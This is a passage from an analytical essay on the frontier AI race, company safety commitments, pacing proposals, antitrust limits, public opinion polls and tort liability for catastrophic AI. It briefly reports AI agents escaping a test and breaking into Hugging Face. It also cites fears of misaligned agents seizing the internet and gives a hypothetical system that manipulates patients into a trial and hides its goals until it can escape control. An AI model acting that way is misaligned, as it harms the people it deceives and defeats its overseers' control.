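Nobody has measured how much an additional competitor speeds up the race. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", although it also gives a company more influence over its rivals. As thezvi points out, a company that races towards superintelligence to lead on safety induces others to race towards both. A leading company can help even rivals it considers reckless by showing which methods work. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it showed that a method others had been exploring could work very well, and competitors then put far more money into it.

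It is also uncertain how soon a rival would replace a firm that dropped out. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, one company's withdrawal might delay a given advance by only a few months. But Amodei also believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, so he cannot treat a few months as worthless. A large company that gave up its main business for fear of human extinction might also persuade governments or rival companies' employees to act, which would make the sixth row of the table more realistic.

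### Every rival can say the same

Suppose there are only two companies. Each believes that its own system would carry a 15% risk and the other's a 20% risk, and that racing adds only 1 percentage point. By the calculation above, each concludes that it should take part. But they cannot both be the safer company. If both systems actually carry a 20% risk, the race exposes humanity to a 21% risk that would not exist if both had stopped. Each company's argument seemed sound, but the danger it used as an excuse existed only because both took part.

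The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modelled such races mathematically. Two players each decide whether to race or pause, depending on the gap between their capabilities, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and how sure they are that there is anything to win. There are four kinds of outcome: both pause, both race, both would prefer to pause but each fears pausing alone, or the leader pauses and the one behind races to catch up. The article applies the model to the United States and China, but companies can face the same choices.

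The replaceability argument is most sympathetic in the third case, in which both companies want to stop but neither trusts the other to do so. Anyone who uses the argument sincerely should therefore be working hard for an agreement or a law that would provide that trust. In the second case, the companies would race even if they trusted each other, and a company that wants to win cannot blame the race entirely on its rival.

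Companies are also poor judges of how safe they are compared with their rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is right to worry about a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale.

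Anthropic may be right about its own safety despite its self-interest, and its staff may know things that outsiders do not. But in the example, the firm's case for joining fails if it underestimates its own risk by a few points, and a company whose income depends on the answer could easily make that mistake. Independent experts should therefore compare the firm's risk with its competitors'. They would need access to every competitor, because a company may know little about any safety record but its own.

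### What companies have promised

In 2023 Anthropic made a safety promise that did not depend on what its rivals did. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and specified safeguards for each level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as acknowledging that this could require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

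Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. One of its executives said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under the new version, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released one at least as good.

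The July 2026 version of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One threshold is reached when an AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that any frontier developer should then make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic's own plans include logging all critical AI development, testing its models' alignment and publishing reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. Anthropic commits to following the industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

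OpenAI had also made its rules depend partly on competitors. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards before the company deployed a model with highly dangerous abilities, but allowed it to relax those requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework called for an internal review of the safety case before the company released a model with certain dangerous abilities. The company described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

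Under such clauses, the least careful company can release all the others from their promises. OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger, but a company that only has to be safer than its worst competitor may still be very unsafe. Like comparisons of marginal risk, the clauses make more sense for the risk that people misuse a system than for the risk that it acts on its own.

Some critics of the change still prefer it to a promise the company would not have kept. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that breaking a commitment openly is more honest than breaking it silently when a new model is ready. Amodei has since written that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise doesn't depend on rivals, but it has no risk threshold, and thezvi doubts that the company would recognise in time that it had been wrong.

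### What companies have held back

Companies have sometimes shown more restraint than their policies required. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) records that from early April 2026 Anthropic provided its Mythos model to only about fifty partner organisations. Models of this class were so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that they were valuable to defenders but dangerous if misused. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, shortly before a government order interrupted access. This was the same model as its new Mythos 5, but with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

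Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This shows that a frontier developer can hold a model back on its own for months and remain among the leaders. But Anthropic was mainly guarding against misuse, and its partners could still use the model. If the danger had come from the model's own goals, limiting access would not have satisfied the duty, because the duty also covers use inside the company.

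OpenAI also slowed down after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It paused training on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In September its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold while the company added new safeguards.

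Days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Perez counts 1,293 signatories, including Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Signing did not commit anyone to withholding a model, but the letter makes it harder for these companies to claim that their rivals would never agree to slow down, since senior people at several of the companies have asked for a way to do so.

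### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, he wrote, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar goals could take over the whole internet. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models.

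He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees, so that outsiders can check whether they keep their commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with support from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal. Karpf objects that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is misleading, because those supervisors are effective only through the threat of serious government penalties. Without penalties, evaluators can tell the public that a company has broken a promise but cannot force it to comply.

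Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how quickly AI can be used to build its successors, and broader measures to control the pace of frontier development. Under the limit on building successors, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, Freedom Bunker reports. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

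The wait would have the greatest effect when progress was fastest. If AI allowed a company to develop a new model every month, each using the one before, a 90-day wait would stretch each cycle to about four months, reducing output from twelve generations a year to three. If each generation took a year anyway, the same wait would lengthen the cycle by at most a quarter. Companies could keep using their older models for research during the wait. The proposal would give people time to study a new model, but unless the agency extended the wait, it would end whether or not they had found the model safe. The duty would prohibit deployment for as long as the risk remained significant.

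Anthropic has adopted a weaker version. When a model advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, but exempts safety work. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has paused the general release of new advanced models too, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Tech Trenches is unimpressed, because Anthropic alone decides when to end the delay and which research counts as safety work, and nobody outside the company had seen its original schedule. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

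Such rules would be hard to check without access to the company. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a successor looks, from outside, exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators could examine records of what each model was doing, so Amodei's speed limit depends heavily on his first step. Not all rivals have slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. This supports Amodei's view that voluntary restraint is not enough. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he writes that regulation is the most effective method because it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The magazine suspects that such rules would mainly benefit companies like his own.

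### Why companies cannot simply agree to stop

If each company fears that the others will continue, the obvious solution is for them all to promise to stop, but American competition law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts judge such agreements in two ways.

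Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, so courts condemn them without examining their effects. For others, courts apply the *rule of reason* and weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. A promise to develop AI more slowly could count as a limit on output. If a court saw it as a "naked" restriction, with no purpose except to limit production, even a compelling safety reason would probably not save it. An agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable would be much safer legally, but it would do much less to end the race because every company could still speed up.

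Amodei recognised the problem and suggested government mediation or a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

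On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer to slow down and the other executives' public support as acceptance. It also cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They want a court order to stop the alleged agreement, and triple damages.

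The lawsuit doesn't show that the companies made an illegal agreement, since several executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything. But it gives companies a reason to be wary of the kind of commitment that would answer the replaceability argument. Even a lawful pact would bind only those who joined it, and Hoffman writes in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (2026) that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "certainly wants no part of one".

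Competition law allows a company to decide independently to withhold its own system, so it is no excuse for deploying one that might kill everyone. It also allows a company to ask for a law that binds all developers, including Meta. Under such a law, no company would have to rely on its rivals' promises.

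## Does the public agree, and how could agreement be built?

A law that binds every developer needs political support, and the collective consent that Häggström wants would require more than that. Polls give some idea of how much people already agree, but they cannot provide that consent.

### How worried people are

Public First, polling for Politico, asked 2,064 American adults in September 2026 how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) adds that 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. Public First also surveyed Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that the share of people who saw at least a moderate risk ranged from 55% to 65% across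 the six countries.

These answers can't be converted into probabilities, because one person may call a 1% chance of extinction "moderate" and another may use the same word for a 30% chance. Very few experts think extinction is almost certain, so some of the 17% were probably expressing alarm more than making an estimate.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

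The public also sees AI as a less likely cause of human extinction than nuclear war. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to choose the three most likely causes from a list, 9 to 16% chose AI and 53 to 65% chose nuclear war (*English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans*). Days before the American midterm elections of November 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that determined their choice.

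### Slowing down, pausing or banning

Pollsters, some of whom have a stake in the answer, have also asked what should happen to AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the AP-NORC poll in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) come from research organisations with no campaign to promote. Fox News ran the poll in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by contrast, is a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes another poll that the same firm ran a year later. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive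 firm, about a bill from two left-wing politicians.

| Poll | Who answered | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether and how to develop "superhuman AI" | 30% never; another 34% only after confirming that it is safe and controllable |
| Fox News (Balara), December 2025 | US registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful; 2 in 10 rapid |
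| Pew Research Center, 17 to 23 February 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly; 19% about right; 2% too slowly |
| Data for Progress (Common Dreams), September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely US voters | A bill to pause advanced AI until a new regulator sets rules, and to ban superintelligence | 68% in favour |
| Politico (IRTAFAX), 13 to 15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 people in each of six Western countries | Pause because AI is already good enough, or continue for the benefits | 45 to 51% pause; 31 to 40% continue |
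| AP-NORC (Labow), 24 to 28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Whether AI is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly; about 25% right; 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| Bryson Gillette (Mousicos), late September 2026 | 1,000 US registered voters | Companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed |

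Support for a pause depends heavily on the other options a poll offers. Politico's respondents could only choose to pause or continue, and 48% of the Americans chose a pause. Quinnipiac also let people choose to slow down, and more of them chose that than stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause over continuing might therefore settle for a milder measure.

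Support also falls when a question mentions a downside of caution. In the Fox News poll, people preferred caution to speed by four to one. Politico asked Americans whether it would be acceptable to fall behind other countries to make AI safer. Only 43% said yes, Sputnik reports, and 37% would rather take the risk and keep the lead. The Fox question also mentioned China, but people could choose caution without accepting that America would lose. The polls were taken nine months apart and their samples differ, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

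The Data for Progress question combined a regulator, a temporary pause and a permanent ban. Someone who mainly wanted the regulator could easily have agreed to all three, so the 68% is weak evidence of support for a ban alone.

People agree most about safety standards. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent standards, even if this slowed development. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, found that voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative offered. The duty not to deploy is more like such a standard than a ban, because a developer could release any system it had shown to be safe enough.

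In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, 58% of respondents thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to, so many must hold both views. But nobody asked them how large a risk they would accept for how many extra years of life, so the survey cannot settle the dispute between Bostrom and Häggström about what people want.

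People who scored higher on a quiz about what AI can already do tended to worry more about it. Among high scorers, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But people who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced were unusually open to unrestricted development. It is hard to tell from these results which way a better-informed public would lean.

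### Opinion outside the West

Most of the polls about extinction come from rich Western countries, though everyone would share the risk. GZERO Media (2026) reported a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam. Just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of migration and energy security. Many described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety, but people in poorer countries tended to be more hopeful. People who thought AI would improve society outnumbered those who thought it would make society worse by the widest margin in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

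Chinese respondents are more hopeful still. More than 85% see AI as more beneficial than harmful, against less than 45% in the United States, according to Stanford University figures cited in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. The article warns that what looks like optimism from outside may be fear. People who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s may embrace AI because they are afraid of being left behind.

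People can be optimistic about AI and still want strict rules. *Survey*, a 2024 article about students at elite Chinese universities, found that they ranked AI lowest among possible causes of human extinction, yet 85% wanted the government to regulate it. The article also describes an older Chinese poll in which support depended heavily on the wording. Only 27% of respondents supported the six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 that the Future of Life Institute had called for in its March 2023 open letter, and 6% supported a pause covering all large models. But 91% supported a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds a similar combination in Southeast Asia, where people are the most optimistic about AI and also trust their governments most to regulate it.

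### What a majority in a poll establishes

Polls are not binding, and a different question might have produced a different majority. Even if 60% of voters told pollsters they would accept a 5% risk of extinction in return for a cure for cancer, developers could not treat this as collective consent.

Polls are better evidence that the public has not consented. A developer who claims that the public has accepted the risk has to explain why 58% of American voters oppose building superintelligence and why, a year earlier, 64% of adults would allow it only once it was safe, or never. If the developer needs the public's permission, widespread and persistent opposition is enough to show that permission is missing, even without a precisely measured or stable majority against AI.

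Polls give legislators a reason to act, but a ban needs a separate justification. Between 31% and 40% of people in the six countries Politico polled want development to continue, and some of them may be ill and waiting for a treatment. Legislators still have to weigh these people's interests and choose a particular rule.

### Public statements and common knowledge

A group can fail to act on a view that nearly all its members hold, because each of them thinks they are alone. Suppose 100 legislators are all privately worried about extinction, but each will say so only after ten others have, so nobody speaks first. If ten of them sign a statement on the same day, the other ninety can follow. The statement creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the others are worried, knows that the others know this too, and so on. It can do this without containing any new information about AI.

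Some evidence suggests that people lack this kind of confidence in one another. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI and 64% thought that this should never happen or should wait until it was safe, so many people apparently expect a development they object to.

The one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk in 2023 was meant to create common knowledge. It asked for no particular policy, so people who disagreed about policy could all sign it. Because heads of AI companies signed it, nobody could easily dismiss extinction risk afterwards as a worry of outsiders. But their companies did not stop developing AI, so agreement about a danger is not enough to prevent it.

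The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, went further. It called for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Requiring both guards against scientists imposing a risk that most people reject, and against a badly informed majority accepting a danger that experts consider far too great. Together the conditions come close to collective consent, although the statement does not specify how many scientists or citizens would have to agree.

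More than 32,000 people soon signed the statement. Bengio and Hinton signed alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who served under President Obama. This variety is useful because people in each political camp can see that some of their own side agree. The statement also reached China, where China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview about it in February 2026 with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under a headline in favor of being slow rather than sorry.

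Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, objected that the statement avoided the hard part, which is how a prohibition would work. A worldwide prohibition might need a global body with dangerous powers, and Ball did not see how existing research could continue before someone had proved superintelligence safe. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of intent can show how much support there is before people work out a plan. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute pointed out that campaigners called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to carry out.

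Alexander and Tegmark are right that a movement can agree on a goal before it has a bill. But people sign a vague statement partly because each can imagine a different prohibition, and some of this support will disappear once there is a bill. The polls also suggest this, since support was lower when people had to accept falling behind other countries.

Some people in the industry have taken public opposition seriously. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, remembers hearing at the company that OpenAI had to win the public over to advanced AI, or people would get angry and not let it be built.

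### Briefing legislators

Staff at the British non-profit ControlAI write to legislators, explain extinction risk to them in a meeting and ask them to support binding rules in public. The method is based on the assumptions that many politicians have never had the argument explained to them, and that each one who speaks up makes it less risky for the next to do so. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call to regulate the most powerful AI systems.

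This is an impressive number for a small organisation, and it shows that politicians will associate themselves with the issue. It is less clear how many minds the briefings changed, because politicians who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic. Supporting a statement is also much easier for a politician than voting for a bill that restricts a powerful industry.

### Warnings from insiders

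Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the resignation posts, in which Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives express more fear in private than to the press.

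People tend to believe a warning more when the person giving it loses something by speaking. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any company shares would have vested. Coxon also admitted things that weakened the accusation, such as never having seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared that growing pressure would force it to do so later. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* describes an interview in which Coxon said that current models pose no risk of extinction.

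The posts drew more than 125 million views. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in a public reply to them, adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Amodei's call to slow down came four days after the resignation. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen joined the calls for a pause that month, arguing that if the technology's developers are clear about the danger, politicians should be too.

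Coxon did not cause all of this, because the Hugging Face break-in and the employees' open letter had already caused alarm in July. Public opinion hardly changed. The share of Americans who thought AI was developing too quickly was 63% in February and 64% in late September. Quinnipiac also found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had changed little since March. Different pollsters asked the questions about pace, so the comparison could hide a small shift, but a large one is unlikely. Warnings from insiders may matter mainly because they give politicians and executives a reason to act on a concern that most of the public already had.

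### Should people condemn those who build it?

Some campaigners think that if building superintelligence endangers everyone, people should treat it as shameful. Moral disapproval deters many kinds of wrongdoing, and AI companies depend on a small number of talented researchers who could work elsewhere. Stigma might persuade some researchers to leave and others never to join.

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues that stoking hostility can backfire. Groups that expect to have to destroy each other stop looking for arrangements that would suit them both, which makes conflict more likely. A conflict between AI companies, governments and campaigners could itself end in catastrophe. Its example is a message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky told the US secretary of war that AI company leaders would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. The article suggests that even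 someone who believes such a thing should think about how often and to whom they say it.

Readers of the article disagreed sharply. One compared AI developers to a mad scientist who performs life-threatening experiments on people without their consent, and said that people would stop the experiments rather than look for a mutually beneficial arrangement with the scientist. Another said that people who warn that a project could kill everyone will not seem to believe it if they avoid harsh words. A third worried about honesty, because plans for governing AI often assume that the heads of rival companies can work together. If some of them dislike each other, this reader argued, people need to be able to say so.

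On the other side, one reader thought it wrong to call people evil for estimating a risk differently, and warned that researchers won't listen to critics who call them that. Another distinguished between telling people they are doing something terrible and telling them they are terrible people. Someone who accepts that they are a terrible person may feel free to behave worse, and others may give up trying to persuade them.

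This distinction resolves much of the dispute. Speaking plainly about the danger requires only the first kind of criticism. Coxon, for example, called the race a "hubristic gamble" but explained that people at Anthropic understood the stakes and believed nobody else would act responsibly. A senior former colleague agreed in public with the main claim, which would have been harder if Coxon had called everyone there a murderer. One case proves little, however, and nobody has measured whether stigma reduces recruitment. Stigma might also drive out the most conscientious researchers first and leave dangerous projects to people who care less.

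### Influential opponents

President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax" in September 2026. He also rejected a ban on superintelligence, arguing that America should lead the AI race, Blaze Media reports. His 2024 voters are less certain, with 44% favouring a pause and 40% wanting development to continue. But nearly half thought the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. A campaign that doesn't address China is therefore unlikely to persuade many of them.

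Parts of the industry have also spent heavily on elections. HR NEWS reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees launched in August 2025, says it raised $125 million in the second half of that year. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The two biggest AI networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. After it became clear how unpopular AI and its data centres were, they put only 5% of their direct spending into contested races in the general election. Supporters of tougher rules also have wealthy donors, and Anthropic backs one of their groups.

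Public worry about AI does not necessarily help either party. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of Americans approved of Trump's handling of AI, but when asked which party would handle it better, the largest group, 39%, trusted neither. Politicians have little to gain from an issue when voters expect little from them and do not reward them for it.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly deals with some of the weaknesses of polls. Organisers select perhaps a hundred people by lottery so that they resemble the population in age, sex, education and region. Members hear and question experts and campaigners from each side, discuss the matter in small groups over several weekends and vote on recommendations. The idea is that ordinary people can judge a difficult question if they have time and good information, and that other citizens will trust a group with no career or investment at stake.

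The best-known successful citizens' assembly was in Ireland. In 2017 its 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion, which politicians had avoided for decades. In a referendum the next year, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. France's climate assembly went less well. President Macron promised its 150 members that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", but the government then weakened or dropped many of them. Members deliberated carefully in both countries, but the Irish assembly had more effect because parliament took up its recommendation and the whole electorate made the final decision.

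Extinction risk would be a harder subject for an assembly than abortion. People can draw on their own experience when they think about abortion, but for AI they would depend on experts who disagree about the risk by a factor of a thousand or more. Whoever chose the experts could strongly influence the result. Surveys that brief people before asking for their opinion are cheaper but have the same weakness. The University of Maryland (2025) questionnaire on AI first describes the technology's benefits, its dangers and the calls for regulation, so someone has to decide what counts as a fair summary.

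An assembly could still answer questions that experts cannot settle for everyone else, such as how much risk is acceptable in return for medical progress and who should bear the burden of proof. It could also include people from all over the world. In 2021 organisers chose 100 people from different countries by lottery to discuss the climate crisis, though no government had to follow their advice. A global assembly on AI would be a better sample of those at risk than any national electorate, but it could not give or refuse consent on their behalf unless governments agreed beforehand to act on its decision.

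## Does existing law already forbid such a deployment?

No American statute in force specifically forbids a developer from deploying an AI system that could kill everyone. Courts can already order people to stop dangerous activities, and older, more general rules against endangering people might apply, but most of those rules are suited to harms that leave survivors who can go to court.

### Negligence

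A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant's failure to take reasonable care caused an injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that AI developers are already exposed to such claims, because companies owe reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages machines around the world. Two years after its publication, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

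In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. A defendant is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the harm. If each death again counts as a loss of $10 million, killing eight billion people is a loss of $80 quadrillion. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that comes to $80 billion. By this formula, a developer should withhold such a model unless doing so would cost more than $80 billion.

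Courts rarely apply the formula so broadly. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over with an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger or the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably examine how a developer tested a model, but not whether anyone should have deployed it at all. A developer that ran all the usual tests might escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

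Following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, although hardly any tugs had them, because a whole industry can be careless. Developers' own warnings also make it hard for them to call a disaster unforeseeable. But a plaintiff ordinarily needs an actual injury, and exposure to a 5% risk of death is not enough. A negligence claim about extinction would therefore be premature before the disaster, and nobody would be left to bring one afterwards.

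### Strict liability and near misses

Some activities are so dangerous that the people who carry them out must pay for any harm they cause, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger are the standard examples. Weil wants courts to apply the same rule to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody understands, so that claimants would not have to prove carelessness.

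Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable, because few firms build frontier AI and the risks may be unusually large. However, courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and usually don't apply this form of liability to products a manufacturer has already sold. Liability is unsettled even when far fewer people die. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss claims over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law does not recognise them.

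Damages also deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. A million deaths at $10 million each come to $10 trillion, which would bankrupt any AI developer. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, one ten times worse would cost it nothing extra, and after an extinction nobody could sue it. Insurance would not cover the shortfall. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors on 10 November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

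Weil's solution is to make companies pay for near misses. Suppose a drug company tells an AI system to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The system struggles to find volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the case shows that the company deployed a system with goals nobody intended, and a more cunning system might have hidden such goals until it could escape human control. Weil would therefore have courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked.

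Let *H* be the cost of the catastrophe, *M* the most that the company and its insurers can pay, and *k* the number of near misses expected for every catastrophe. To make the company bear the full expected cost, each near miss has to cost it *H*/*k*. It can pay this only if

*H* ≤ *k* × *M*.

In Weil's example, there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, so punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. If that maximum were $1 trillion, they could cover $1 quadrillion, or 100 million deaths at $10 million each. Covering extinction would require 80,000 near misses for every catastrophe. With only ten, punitive damages would cover a million deaths.

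Nobody knows the real ratio of near misses to catastrophes, and it could be very low for the systems that matter most, because an AI that waits until it can succeed gives no warning. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve models in advance, as they do with drugs.

The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court has held that they should rarely exceed nine times the ordinary damages. If the Hugging Face break-in had caused $5 million of damage, the usual maximum would be $45 million. Courts may consider worse harm that the plaintiff narrowly escaped, but in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, who would be almost everyone in an extinction case.

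Weil's proposal would still give companies a strong reason to prevent large but survivable disasters. But because it puts a price on risk, a company that expected enormous profits could decide to pay and deploy anyway, which the duty not to deploy would forbid.

### Reckless endangerment

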